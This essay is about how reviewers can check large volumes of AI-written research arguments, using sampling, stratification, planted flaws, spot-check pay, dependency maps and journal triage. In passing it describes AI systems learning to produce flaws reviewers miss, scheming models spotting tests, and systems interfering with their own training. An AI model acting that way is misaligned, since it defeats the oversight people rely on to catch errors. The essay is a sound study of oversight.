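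Sampling is attractive mainly because the amount reviewers have to read hardly depends on how much the AI systems write. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* includes a plan to test for African swine fever on Atauro Island in Timor-Leste. The planners needed 29 samples to detect an infection rate of 10% in a population of 5,000, and would have needed 30 for a population of five million. If 1% of arguments are flawed and reviewers notice 30% of flaws, reading 998 arguments gives them a 95% chance of finding a flaw, whether the batch contains a hundred thousand or a hundred million. Sampling helps little in small batches, though. For the same chance in a batch of 1,000, reviewers have to read about 860.

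### What follows from a clean sample

If reviewers read 998 arguments and find no flaws, then the flaw rate is below 1%, or they were unlucky in a way that happens at most 5% of the time, or their detection rate is lower than they thought. The probability that the flaw rate is below 1% also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the review, so it need not be 95%.

Suppose a team thinks there is a 90% chance that an AI system makes serious errors in 1% of its arguments, and a 10% chance that it makes none. After a clean sample, there is still a 31% chance that the system has the 1% error rate. If the team had started at 50% instead of 90%, that chance would be about 5%. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* therefore gives separate formulas for achieving a chosen probability of detecting disease and for reaching a chosen probability, after sampling, that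 the disease is absent.

Finding no errors in a sample does not remove any from the arguments that nobody read. In a batch of a million arguments, a flaw rate just under 1% leaves almost 10,000 flawed ones.

Requiring a sample with no flaws also rejects many good batches. If only one argument in 1,000 is flawed, a sample of 299 contains at least one flaw 26% of the time. A team could instead read 473 arguments and accept the batch if at most one is flawed. This gives the same protection against a 1% flaw rate and rejects the batch with one flaw in 1,000 only 8% of the time, provided reviewers notice every flaw.

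False alarms complicate the count. If reviewers wrongly object to 5% of sound arguments, a sample of 998 produces about 50 mistaken objections. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* handles a similar problem in tapeworm testing by allowing some positive results. For a target infection rate of 1%, a region passes if fewer than 15 of 500 people test positive. Setting that threshold requires knowing how often the test gives false alarms, and an overestimate could lead officials to declare an infected region clear.

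Vets usually prefer to investigate every positive test result until they have confirmed or dismissed it, so they can assume no false alarms remain. Reviewers can settle objections in the same way when the objection is a counterexample or a misquoted source. If each objection takes one meeting of three reviewer-hours, settling 50 mistaken objections would take 150 hours. Some objections to conceptual arguments stay in dispute however long people discuss them, and in those cases the team can report only a range for the number of flaws.

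AI-written conceptual research probably still has too many flaws for clean samples to be the main concern. If 20% of arguments are flawed and reviewers detect 30% of the flawed ones, they would find their first flaw after about 17 arguments on average. The sample is then mainly useful for estimating how bad the work is and where the errors are.

### Looking harder where errors are likely

A uniform sample gives every argument the same chance of selection. In stratified sampling, reviewers divide the arguments into groups, or strata, and sample each group separately, so they can spend more time on the groups where they expect problems.

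In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 AI-written arguments, 9,000 make routine points about existing papers, and 2% of these are flawed. The other 1,000 extrapolate from today's AI models to much stronger ones, and 20% of these are flawed. The true overall flaw rate is therefore 3.8%. The team can review 200 arguments and, for simplicity, notices every flaw. Each standard error in the table is the typical distance, in percentage points, between an estimate and the true rate.

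| | Uniform sample | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Routine arguments reviewed | 180 | 100 |
| Extrapolations reviewed | 20 | 100 |
| Flaws found, on average | 7.6 | 22 |
| Standard error, overall flaw rate | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| Standard error, extrapolations | 8.9 | 4.0 |

For the same number of reviews, the stratified sample finds nearly three times as many flaws and halves the uncertainty about the extrapolations, and the overall estimate is no worse. The team has to reweight the results, because half the sample came from a tenth of the batch. Weighting each group by its real size gives an overall flaw rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%, compared with an unweighted rate of 11% (22 flaws in 200 arguments).

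If the team guesses wrong and both groups have a flaw rate of 3.8%, the standard error of the stratified estimate rises to 1.7 points. Ignoring differences in detection rates can cause a larger error. If reviewers notice 60% of the routine flaws but only 20% of the flaws in the extrapolations, the reweighted estimate is about 1.5%, because they miss most of the flaws in the group that contains the most.

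Teams can also make an argument's chance of selection proportional to its consequence, measured, for instance, by how many later claims depend on it. If one argument has a 50% chance of selection and another has 1%, a flaw in the first counts as two in the estimated total and a flaw in the second as 100. A single flaw found in an argument with a low chance of selection can therefore change the estimate greatly. The team can avoid this by instead estimating how much of the total consequence rests on flawed arguments, which may be what a decision-maker wants to know anyway. When selection is proportional to consequence, the share of sampled arguments that are flawed gives that estimate. This method requires somebody to score the arguments for consequence before the review.

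### Stopping early

Reviewers needn't fix the sample size in advance. A team that requires 299 clean arguments can stop at the first confirmed flaw. If 10% of the arguments are flawed and reviewers notice every flaw, they will stop after checking ten arguments on average.

A sequential test extends the idea by letting good results end the review early too. Suppose a team wants to distinguish a flaw rate of 1% from one of 10%, with about a 5% chance of error either way. It keeps a score that starts at zero, subtracting 1 for every sound argument and adding 24 for every flawed one. It accepts the batch if the score reaches −31 and rejects it if the score reaches +31. Starting from zero, 31 sound arguments in a row are enough to accept the batch, and two flawed ones close together are enough to reject it.

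A comparable plan with a fixed sample requires reviewers to check 61 arguments. The sequential test requires about 40 on average if the flaw rate is 1% and about 24 if it is 10%, though a borderline batch can require more than 61. The team must choose its stopping rule before it begins, because reviewers who stop whenever the results look good will accept too many bad batches.

### Planting flaws in the queue

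All of these plans depend on the detection rate, which a team can estimate by adding arguments with deliberately planted flaws to the ordinary review queue.

Every day, airports test their security screeners with threat image projection software, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into scans of passengers' bags and records whether the screeners report them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe the system in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. The planted images also keep screeners alert, because real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise become less inclined to report anything. The same could happen to reviewers who read mostly sound arguments.

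A review team might plant 50 flawed arguments and find that its reviewers catch 30. The estimated detection rate is then 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. If the same reviewers found flaws in 12 of 100 real arguments, the best estimate is that 20 were flawed, with a range of 17 to 26 from the uncertainty about detection alone. At two hours each, reviewing the planted arguments takes 100 reviewer-hours, a whole week for the ten-person team, not counting the time needed to write them. The team also has to list the planted arguments and withdraw them all afterwards so that nobody builds on one.

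Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, and a study of airport screening gives some reason for concern. Screeners at the airport in the study caught an average of 88% of planted threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images, deliberately including more of the images that screeners had missed. After correcting for this, they found that about 34% of images contained a visible artifact, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it was projected onto a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose, since two thirds of the images looked realistic. The ratings are screeners' opinions, and they don't show how often screeners caught a threat by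 spotting the artifact instead of the weapon.

A planted flaw in a conceptual argument can leave similar traces. If someone weakens premise 3 of a finished argument, later paragraphs may still rely on the original version. Style can also reveal the flaw. The raters in Cooper and colleagues' project couldn't see where a critique came from, but they could often tell when a language model had written it. A human edit to a machine-written essay might therefore stand out.

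A more basic problem is that people can plant only errors they understand. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some mistakes that people wouldn't. In their example, an AI researcher tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model. A person planting errors would probably not think of that one, and reviewers might not think to look for it.

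Tests for disease sometimes do worse in the field as well. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* describes a blood test for a cattle disease that detected 83% of infections under experimental conditions but 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. Later field trials in Serbia and North Macedonia found 75% to 80%, so the gap was smaller than it first appeared. The vets could check this by running more trials on infected cattle, but reviewers have no independent test for flaws that everyone misses.

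Overestimating the detection rate makes a sample too small. If reviewers catch 60% of planted flaws, the formula gives a sample of 498 arguments for a 95% chance of finding at least one flaw when 1% of arguments are flawed. If they catch only 30% of real flaws, that chance falls to 78%.

Arguments that reviewers accepted and someone later refuted might make better seeds, since their flaws have already got past a real review. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one team prompt an AI system to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to catch them. Errors hidden on purpose could be harder to find than ordinary ones, so the two kinds of seed would give a range, though neither includes flaws that nobody has noticed.

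### Paying reviewers after spot checks

A team can use the same checks to decide how much to pay its reviewers, or whom to retrain. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compares two ways to pay students who grade each other's essays. One is to pay them for agreeing with each other. The other is to have a trusted grader mark a random share of the essays, pay students according to how well they match those marks, and pay a flat rate for the other essays.

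Paying for agreement can reward graders who don't read the essays. If all the students base their grades on length, they agree perfectly with almost no effort, and none of them gains by reading carefully. Reviewers of AI-written arguments could coordinate in the same way on a confident tone or a long list of references. Gao and colleagues prove that a payment scheme using only the graders' own reports can't guarantee that honest, careful grading is the most rewarding outcome for the group if its designer doesn't know how those reports are likely to be distributed.

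With spot checks, each reviewer's pay depends only on their own work. Suppose the team checks each review with probability *q*, careful work takes effort that the reviewer values at *c*, and a checked reviewer earns *G* more on average for careful work than for skimming. Careful work is then worth the effort when *q* is at least *c*/*G*. For example, suppose careful review takes two hours, worth about $140, and matches the trusted verdict 80% of the time, while skimming matches it half the time. With a $1,000 bonus for matching, *G* is $300, and the team has to check about 47% of reviews. With a $5,000 bonus, it has to check about 9%.

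Gao and colleagues found that, for all the agreement-based schemes they examined, combining rewards for agreement with spot checks requires at least as many checks as spot checks alone, even though the combination uses more information. The checks have to be frequent enough to draw people away from a shortcut when they are rewarded for taking the same one as everyone else. The comparison counts only the checks and ignores the size of the rewards, which is reasonable for grades or points but not for money. Gao and colleagues also report that a spot-checking system worked in a large class over three years.

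Spot checks are also less effective when flaws are rare. If 1% of arguments are flawed, a reviewer who approves everything unread will match a perfect trusted reviewer 99% of the time. One of the payment formulas in the paper corrects for this by subtracting a reward for chance agreement, so approving everything earns nothing on average. But then even a perfect reviewer earns only about 2% of the full reward per check. If half of the checked arguments contain planted flaws, a perfect reviewer earns 50%, so planting flaws makes spot checks a much stronger incentive.

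Gao and colleagues assume that the trusted reports may be noisy but not biased. But when a task is hard to supervise, the trusted expert may well share the reviewers' blind spots, and the payments would then reward reviewers for repeating the expert's mistake. A reviewer who was the only one to see a real flaw would lose money. Planted flaws avoid this problem because whoever wrote them knows the answer.

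Judging individuals also takes more checks than judging a team. Suppose a team retrains anyone who finds fewer than five of ten planted flaws. A reviewer who catches 60% of flaws on average would fail 17% of the time, and one who catches 30% would pass 15% of the time. Screeners can look at many planted images in a day, but ten planted arguments take 20 hours to read.

### When arguments fail together

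The sample-size formula treats each argument as separate evidence about the flaw rate, which is unrealistic if one AI system wrote them all. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find that a new AI system isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, then all ten are flawed.

Clustered errors reduce the effective size of a sample. If a sample contains *m* arguments from each family, and the correlation between flaws within a family is *ρ*, it contains about as much information as

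*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent arguments. With ten arguments per family and a correlation of 0.5, a sample of 299 is worth only 54. The chance of finding a flaw at a 1% flaw rate falls from 95% to about 42%, even if reviewers notice every flaw. One remedy is to take more samples. The researchers in *Salmonella spp. transmission in a vertically integrated poultry operation* calculated that they needed about 300 birds, then sampled the equivalent of 1,000, partly because infections might be clustered. Taking one argument from each of 299 families would be cheaper, if the team can identify the families.

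Clustering can also help the team, because finding one flaw may let reviewers reject a whole family of arguments. Suppose 1,000 arguments fall into 20 families of 50, and every argument in one family depends on the same false premise, so that 5% of the arguments are flawed. Reviewers read three arguments from each family, or 60 in total, and each reviewer notices 30% of flaws. If they miss errors independently, they have a 66% chance of finding the false premise, and can then reject all 50 arguments that depend on it. If the 50 flaws were unrelated, the same 60 reviews would find about one.

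Reviewers can easily group two papers that use the same technique. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that other connections will be unknown, and that groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them seem related. Arguments from a single model share its training data and biases, so at some level they may all belong to one group.

### When the process changes

A sample supports conclusions about unread arguments only if the same process produced both. A new model, a different prompt or a new set of questions could change the flaw rate, and the team would then have to start counting again. The ten-person team needs 20 weeks to read 998 arguments, and by then the developer may have replaced the system that wrote them.

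Vets have a similar problem when infection can enter a clean herd between tests. Meletis and colleagues describe models that carry forward evidence from earlier tests while allowing for new infection. If a team is 95% confident in an AI system today, and each week there is a 2% chance of an unnoticed change for the worse, the team's confidence falls to about 78% after ten weeks. Meletis and colleagues note that the chance of infection entering a herd is almost impossible to estimate from data, because there are too few comparable cases. A review team would also have to guess the chance of an unnoticed change, although it could ask the developer to announce every change.

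Arguments can also become unreliable after review. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a new AI system that learns to interfere with its own training. Every paper that assumed this wouldn't happen would become unreliable at once, however carefully people had checked it.

### When one argument matters most

The average flaw rate can be low even when many of the most important arguments are flawed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 arguments are each essential to an important decision or to many later claims. If 10 of those are flawed and the other 990 arguments are sound, the overall flaw rate is 1%. This pattern is plausible because a claim about how a much stronger AI system will behave is both more important and harder to get right than a summary of an experiment. A random sample of 299 arguments has only a 30% chance of including any particular one.

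Small risks also add up. If a decision requires 50 arguments to be sound, and each has an independent 1% chance of being flawed, there is a 39% chance that at least one is flawed. The team should therefore read every argument behind a major decision and sample the rest.

An AI system could choose the key papers, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people would then have to trust its judgement about which ones matter most. They also propose having an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and scoring that system on how well another can predict the original conclusions from them. Reviewers would have much less to read, but if the original papers share a mistake, a faithful condensed version will repeat it and still score well.

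### When the system learns from the reviewers

The most serious objection to sampling is that an AI system trained on reviewers' verdicts may learn to produce the flaws that reviewers miss. Suppose 10% of its arguments are flawed and reviewers notice 60% of those. If training removes only the kinds of flaw that reviewers notice, 4% of the arguments are still flawed, but reviewers will find none of them, even if they read the whole batch.

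Seeded flaws can make this worse. If they are of the old, noticeable kinds, reviewers will keep finding 60% of them. When reviewers find no other flaws, the team will divide zero by that 60% detection rate and conclude that the arguments contain no serious flaws.

Developers can keep the verdicts from these checks out of the training data and have different people do the checking, but they can still undo this protection by changing the system and sampling again until it passes. If reviewers notice every flaw, a system with a 1% flaw rate passes the 299-argument test about 5% of the time. If a developer tries 20 versions with the same flaw rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

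## Which arguments should get the scarce reviewing hours?

If a major decision rests on 50 arguments, reviewing them all at nine reviewer-hours each takes the ten-person team four and a half weeks. The decision may be due sooner, and other decisions will need reviews too, so the team has to choose which arguments to read first and which to leave unread.

### Loss avoided per hour

Suppose people will rely on an argument unless a reviewer finds a serious flaw in it. The probability that it contains one is *p*. Reviewers who spend *h* hours on a flawed argument notice the flaw with probability *d*, and noticing it avoids a loss of *L*, the harm that would follow if the flaw stood. On average the review avoids a loss of *pdL*, so each reviewer-hour avoids

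*pdL* / *h*.

The team should start with the highest-scoring argument and work down the list until its hours run out. An hour moved to a lower-scoring argument would prevent less loss.

Ranking arguments by the expected harm prevented per hour of review can put a probably sound argument ahead of a doubtful one. Suppose a central argument, one whose failure would overturn many later claims or an important decision, has a 5% chance of being flawed. A flaw would do 30 units of harm, and reviewers have an even chance of finding it in five hours. The argument's score is 0.05 × 0.5 × 30 / 5 = 0.15. An argument on a side issue has a 40% chance of being flawed, but a flaw would do only 1 unit of harm, and reviewers have an even chance of finding it in two hours. Its score is 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.10. The team should read the central argument first, although the other one is eight times as likely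 to be flawed.

If that review finds nothing, the chance that the argument the conclusion depends on is flawed falls to about 2.6%. Having a second, independent reader check it would then avoid only 0.08 units per hour, so reviewers should check the side issue next.

The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound arguments, and losing a sound argument does a sixth as much harm as accepting a flawed one. The scores then become nearly equal, at 0.103 and 0.098.

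An argument that reviewers can't judge also gets a low score. If they had only a 2% chance of noticing a flaw in the load-bearing argument, its score would drop to 0.006. The low score is a good reason to spend the hours elsewhere, but it doesn't make the argument safe to use. The team would have to find reviewers with different training or avoid relying on the argument.

### Where the numbers come from

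| Number | Who can supply it | How wrong it might be |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw probability | Reviewers, from a random sample of similar arguments | Threefold |
| Detection rate | Whoever plants known flaws in the queue | Twofold |
| Loss if the flaw stands | Whoever will act on the conclusion | Tenfold |
| Hours needed | Records of earlier reviews | One and a half times |

The last column contains guesses, and the loss is surely the hardest number to estimate, because nobody has records of how much harm false conclusions about very capable AI systems do. If the four errors are independent, the score could easily be wrong by a factor of 14, which makes a difference between 0.15 and 0.10 meaningless. About three quarters of the variance (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the loss. The rule is useful for separating arguments whose scores differ by a factor of a hundred, so a team might as well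 sort losses into rough bands of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

The people who supply the estimates may also have an interest in them. An author who wants a review has a reason to exaggerate the stakes, and a developer who wants to release a system has a reason to play them down. Even if the estimates are honest, many arguments at the top of a long list will be there because somebody overestimated their importance. Keeping some hours for a random sample helps catch important arguments that were scored too low.

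Scoring 1,000 arguments at ten minutes each would itself take 167 reviewer-hours, more than the team has in a week, and the team may not learn much from a quicker look. In Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026), the bioethics editor Anna Wexler says AI makes articles sound better although the underlying argument "isn't quite there". DSHR's Blog (2026) relays a similar warning from a co-founder of arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. He says its volunteer moderators often can't recognise worthless AI-written papers from the abstract, or even by skimming the full text.

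### Mapping what depends on what

A team can avoid scoring every argument separately by working out how the arguments depend on each other. An argument map is a diagram with each claim in a box and arrows from premises to the conclusions they support. The next table shows a hypothetical map of four claims about a new AI system.

| Conclusion | Its own evidence | Shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| It won't lie to its operators | Honesty tests | It will behave after release as it does in tests |
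| It won't sabotage research | Staged opportunities for sabotage | It will behave after release as it does in tests |
| It won't help with weapons | Dangerous requests from testers | It will behave after release as it does in tests |
| A program it wrote gives correct results | A proof covering every possible input | None |

If the reviewers already accept the evidence in the middle column, checking the shared premise settles the first three conclusions together. All three follow if the premise holds, and none has enough support if it fails. Three separate nine-hour reviews would take 27 reviewer-hours, and each group of reviewers might take the premise for granted.

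Mapping makes a large difference to the ten papers on scheming that Bowkis and colleagues imagine. The papers might all share the persona selection model, roughly the idea that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned from text. Suppose a team starts with a 20% chance that the system is scheming, and each paper on its own would halve the odds. If the papers were independent, all ten together would lower the chance to about 1 in 4,000.

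Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the chance of scheming stays at 20%. The overall chance of scheming is then about 2%, some 80 times what it would be if the theory were certainly right, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong. An eleventh paper using the same theory would lower the overall chance by about a hundredth of a percentage point, while a review that halved the chance that the theory is wrong would lower it to about 1%. The reviewing hours should clearly go to the theory.

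Bowkis and colleagues note that people who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, have proposed using Bayesian belief networks for this type of calculation. These networks give each claim a probability that depends on the claims feeding into it. Somebody still has to supply the 10% by judging how likely the theory is to be wrong.

To find the premises that conclusions depend on, a map of the arguments has to record whether each conclusion needs all of its premises or any one of them. Counting links isn't enough, because fifty papers may cite a claim in passing without needing it, and a conclusion with two independent lines of support survives the loss of either. The map also has to include unstated premises, and a shared assumption is easy to leave out because everyone in the field makes it. Asking a reader from another field what each step takes for granted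 may help, though it adds to the reviewing hours.

### One claim in one hour

Once a team knows which premise matters most, it can use the one-hour reviews of specific cruxes that Lorenzo Pacchiardi suggested to The Unjournal. One person could read the whole argument for six hours and pick out steps for four specialists to review for an hour each, for a total of ten reviewer-hours. Having three people each read for six hours and then meet for one takes 21. With the first approach, the team could cover ten arguments a week instead of about five, but only one person would read each argument in full.

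In a synthesis of its team's responses, The Unjournal names a candidate for such a review, the philosopher Toby Ord's claim about how fast AI will improve. Ord attributes about 60% of the speed of progress in the era of GPT-2 to GPT-4 to growing computing power, and 40% to everything else. He thinks about half of the boost from computing power is going away, which would leave 70% of the earlier speed (30% + 40%) unless something else makes up the difference.

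The specialist's hour is better spent checking the estimate that half of the boost from computing power is going away than checking the 60/40 split, because the first estimate could change the forecast more. If computing power accounted for anywhere between 40% and 80% of the earlier speed, the forecast would range from 80% down to 60% of that speed. If anywhere from none to all of the boost were going away, the forecast would range from 100% down to 40%. A good specialist might also ask whether the two parts can simply be added. If researchers need computing power to try out new ideas, losing some of it would slow the other 40% as well.

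Choosing the exact claim to review takes care. According to the synthesis, Ord's position is more modest than the headline reading of it, which is that a leading training method is close to its limit. A specialist who spent the hour refuting that reading would not have addressed Ord's argument.

Pacchiardi also proposed booking reviewers' time before choosing the paper, and paying them more for the flexibility. This saves the weeks an editor spends looking for a reviewer, but it works only if the reviewers can handle whichever paper is chosen.

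AI systems could help to isolate the crucial step in an argument. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question and narrow their disagreement until a person has to judge only one point. Bowkis and colleagues think this might let a reviewer identify a flawed piece of research from a single crucial step. They doubt it would work for an overall safety assessment, which draws on many pieces of research to judge how likely an AI system is to be safe to deploy. Debate suits deductive arguments, which fail if any one step is wrong, but a safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on each other, and existing forms of debate have no satisfactory way to recombine them.

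### Letting an AI system condense the research

Bowkis and colleagues propose having AI condense a body of research, which they call compactification. This would leave reviewers with less to read. If five condensed papers replaced a release of 722, the ten-person team could spend 21 reviewer-hours on each and finish in about a week. Spending nine hours on each of the originals would take 65 weeks.

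But, as Bowkis and colleagues object, an AI system that picks out the key papers also determines what reviewers never see. Their proposed test partly answers this objection. It scores the condensed papers by how well a second AI system can predict the original conclusions from them. A system that left out a major line of research would lose many marks, and developers could train it to raise its score. The test works less well for a single crucial result. Suppose each of the 722 papers has one conclusion, and one of those conclusions is that a widely used safety test fails under certain conditions. A system that left it out would lose about 0.14% of the marks. Developers could give that conclusion more weight, but somebody would first have to know that it was important.

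The second system might also guess conclusions from general knowledge, so a fair test would compare its score with and without the condensed papers. Training on the score could also produce papers that are informative to an AI system but hard for people to follow. Giving some of the prediction questions to human readers would reveal this.

Compactification is so far only an idea for future research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI judgement on research problems that have known outcomes but were completed too recently to be in a model's training data. A team could test compactification on the same problems by giving an AI system the early papers from a project, asking which ones matter most, and comparing its choices with what later proved important. A good result would be encouraging, although the test could only account for errors that somebody eventually found.

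### How journals and archives ration attention

Nobody relies on a submission that a journal leaves unread, so the journal's editors are mainly looking for good papers. The useful score for them is the chance that a paper is good, times the chance that referees recognise this, times the paper's value, divided by the hours needed. A high chance of a serious flaw therefore lowers an argument's priority for a journal, but raises it for a safety team that might otherwise use the argument unreviewed. A safety team that uses only what it has reviewed is in the same position as the journal.

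The usual way to save referees' time is desk rejection, in which an editor turns a paper down without sending it out. If the paper would otherwise have received two six-hour reviews, this saves about 12 reviewer-hours, minus the editor's time. *Peer Review Triage* (Swain, 2026) reports that editors desk-rejected about 2.5 manuscripts for each one they accepted in 2025, up from 1.7 in 2022. Swain works for Silverchair, the publishing-technology company that collected the figures. She asks whether editors have raised their standards or are just overwhelmed, but the rejection rate could rise in either case. Sending a random sample of desk-rejected papers to referees would help answer her question.

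Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who edits a journal, says in a comment on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* that he suspected a dozen or so papers of being substantially AI-written, and only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee rather than desk-reject. About half of the dozen argued that AI can't really know or testify to anything. The philosopher Daniel Greco writes there that the likely AI papers he has seen go on for pages saying very little or have other serious problems, so he can recommend rejection without mentioning AI. These are two people's impressions, and they leave out any AI-written papers the two didn't recognise.

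Some defects are quick to check. The Prindle Institute (2026) describes Arandjelović's accusation that an article contained invented citations and references that didn't support its claims. An editor can check in minutes whether a cited work exists, but checking whether it supports the claim takes longer.

Desk rejection loses good papers when an editor doesn't see their merits at once. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Limits on article submissions during a specified time period?* (2026) had just received a desk rejection for an article that several other journals had sent to referees. Full review also loses good work. Jamie Dreier, a founding editor of the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, says in a comment on Daily Nous' *Philosophy’s Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025) that the journal rejects many papers that other philosophers would consider publishable.

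Some journals cap the number of papers an author can submit. *Mind*, a leading philosophy journal, allows each corresponding author one submission in any twelve months. Commenters on Leiter Reports say that *Philosophical Review* has the same limit, that the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* allows two a year and only one at a time, and that *Faith and Philosophy* allows two per calendar year. A cap makes authors do some of the choosing, and they know their own work best. It discourages them from submitting papers with little chance of acceptance, and someone who produces ten AI-assisted papers a year can still send each of these journals only one or two. But a cap doesn't limit how many different people submit.

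A submission cap excludes good work by authors who have several strong papers, or one strong paper and bad luck. The cap at *Mind* apparently counts desk rejections, so a hasty decision can shut an author out for a year. One commenter calls such restrictions a disservice to the profession and thinks the leading journals should expand to handle more papers. A laboratory could similarly let each AI system submit only its ten best arguments a week, but it would then depend on the system to identify them.

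*Time for Slow Philosophy* proposes reducing the incentive to submit so much work by having academic employers judge candidates on their best work instead of everything they have published. Referees might be more willing to help if people sent them only their best work. The change would disadvantage academics who produce a lot of good-enough work.

**Closed periods.** *Noûs* and *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* stop taking new papers for part of the year, and the Philosophy of the City Journal's *Pause in submission acceptance* (2025) announced an unplanned pause because the journal was understaffed. Closing gives editors time to clear a backlog, but it reduces the total work only if some authors go elsewhere or give up, since the rest can submit when the journal reopens. It delays or loses papers that are ready during the closure, regardless of their quality.

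**Length limits.** The Journal of Philosophy returns papers of more than 12,000 words, and Daily Nous has announced a forum for philosophical aesthetics, *(Æ)Lab:999*, with a limit of 999 words. Short papers take less time to read, and an author can't hide a weak step in fifty pages. But some arguments need more space, and an author may cut replies to objections to meet the limit, leaving the referee to work them out.

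A submission fee deters people who don't expect to succeed. If an invitation to resubmit were worth $1,000 to every author, the invitation rates at *Organization Science* would make submitting worth $32 on average for a mostly AI-written manuscript and $119 for a mostly human-written one, so a $50 fee would deter only people submitting mostly AI-written manuscripts. But a fee would also deter good philosophers who have no grant or salary to pay it from, and it would hardly affect a large AI company. Inside a company, a weekly allowance of reviewer-hours for each research team would probably work better than a fee.

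In 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed and accepted them. According to 404 Media, arXiv complained that many low-effort submissions were "little more than annotated bibliographies". The Decoder reports that arXiv may extend the rule to other fields if they receive similar waves of AI-generated papers.

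Requiring peer review before a position paper can go on arXiv saves moderators' time by moving the work to referees, so it doesn't create any review capacity. It is also harder on conceptual work than on experiments, because position papers, which argue for what a field should do or believe, have to wait, while papers reporting new results can still go straight to arXiv. Good position papers on urgent questions will appear months later, or somewhere else. The Stanford Digital Repository has invited affected Stanford authors to post their papers there immediately.

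Some journals now reject papers without judging them because they lack reviewers. Swain reports that the share of reviewers who accept an invitation fell from 43% in 2018 to 22.3% in 2024, and that a journal now sends an average of 4.5 invitations to get one review. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, December 2026) reproduces a letter declining Turner's bioinformatics paper because submissions had outgrown the journal's reviewing capacity. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for another journal in six months.

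By rejecting papers without review, the journal saves all the reviewing time but loses good papers as well as bad ones. At least the letter was candid about the reason. An editor who vaguely cites quality when the real problem is capacity misleads the author and anyone who later treats the rejection as evidence about the paper.

If a journal is going to turn papers away regardless of quality, it could hold a lottery among those that pass a basic check. Some research funders already do this with grant applications of similar merit. A lottery saves the time spent on ranking, and nobody can influence the draw by polishing a paper. Even in a busy month, a good paper has the same chance as any other in the draw. A lottery makes most sense where reviewers can't reliably rank the candidates, as with the grant applications on which different panels barely agreed.

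A lottery makes much less sense when the stakes differ widely and someone can tell which arguments matter more. If other work depends heavily on 20 of each week's 1,000 arguments and a team can review 11 a week, a pure lottery will pick one of the 20 about once every five weeks on average. A lottery is better kept for arguments that the team can't rank.

### Does it matter who wrote the argument?

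Several philosophy journals have tried the simpler filter of refusing papers written by AI. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reports that the journal *Ethics* won't consider submissions authored or co-authored by an AI tool, and that authors must disclose any AI-generated text they use. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* at first did the opposite, knowingly publishing an article that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, mostly wrote from a thesis supplied by the philosopher Simon Goldstein. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a heavy-handed PhD supervisor.

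Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the journal's explanation that journals also identify talented researchers, and that there are few other ways to do this. That may be a good reason for a journal to prohibit AI-authored content, but it has no bearing on whether an argument is sound.

*A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, published on Daily Nous in July 2026, presents Eric Schwitzgebel's argument for favoring texts written by human experts. He grants that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it. But readers have little time, and they need evidence about which texts deserve it before they read them. He thinks experts still reason better than language models and choose words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of, so knowing that an expert wrote a text is evidence that it is worth reading. An expert's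 approval of a machine's text is weaker evidence, because it is easy to accept an approximate word that you would never have chosen yourself.

One commenter says that before AI, they assumed a difficult passage would make sense if they struggled with it long enough. They have no such confidence when the passage comes from Claude. A reviewer in this position has to decide whether to spend another hour on a hard paragraph, and may give up on a good argument.

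Patrick Lin, another philosopher, defends ignoring AI-assisted posts simply as a way to manage his reading, since people can use AI to produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them. An anecdote from Easwaran supports Lin. Someone working on AI proofs at OpenAI told Easwaran about generating roughly 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. At that rate, a reader choosing at random would open about 100 papers to find one worth reading.

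Dale Miller replies that publication in a journal like *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters afterwards who wrote the paper. This is a good point about readers, but referees have to read the paper before that evidence exists. Another commenter answers that published papers vary a lot in quality and the author has usually thought about the topic much longer than the referees.

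Eli Alshanetsky accepts that an expert's choice of words is valuable but objects to requiring human authorship. Without a public way to verify authorship, editors have to rely on pledges and their own sense of what sounds human. Unknown authors would suffer most, because nobody has a reason to trust their word, and anonymous review would be harder to maintain.

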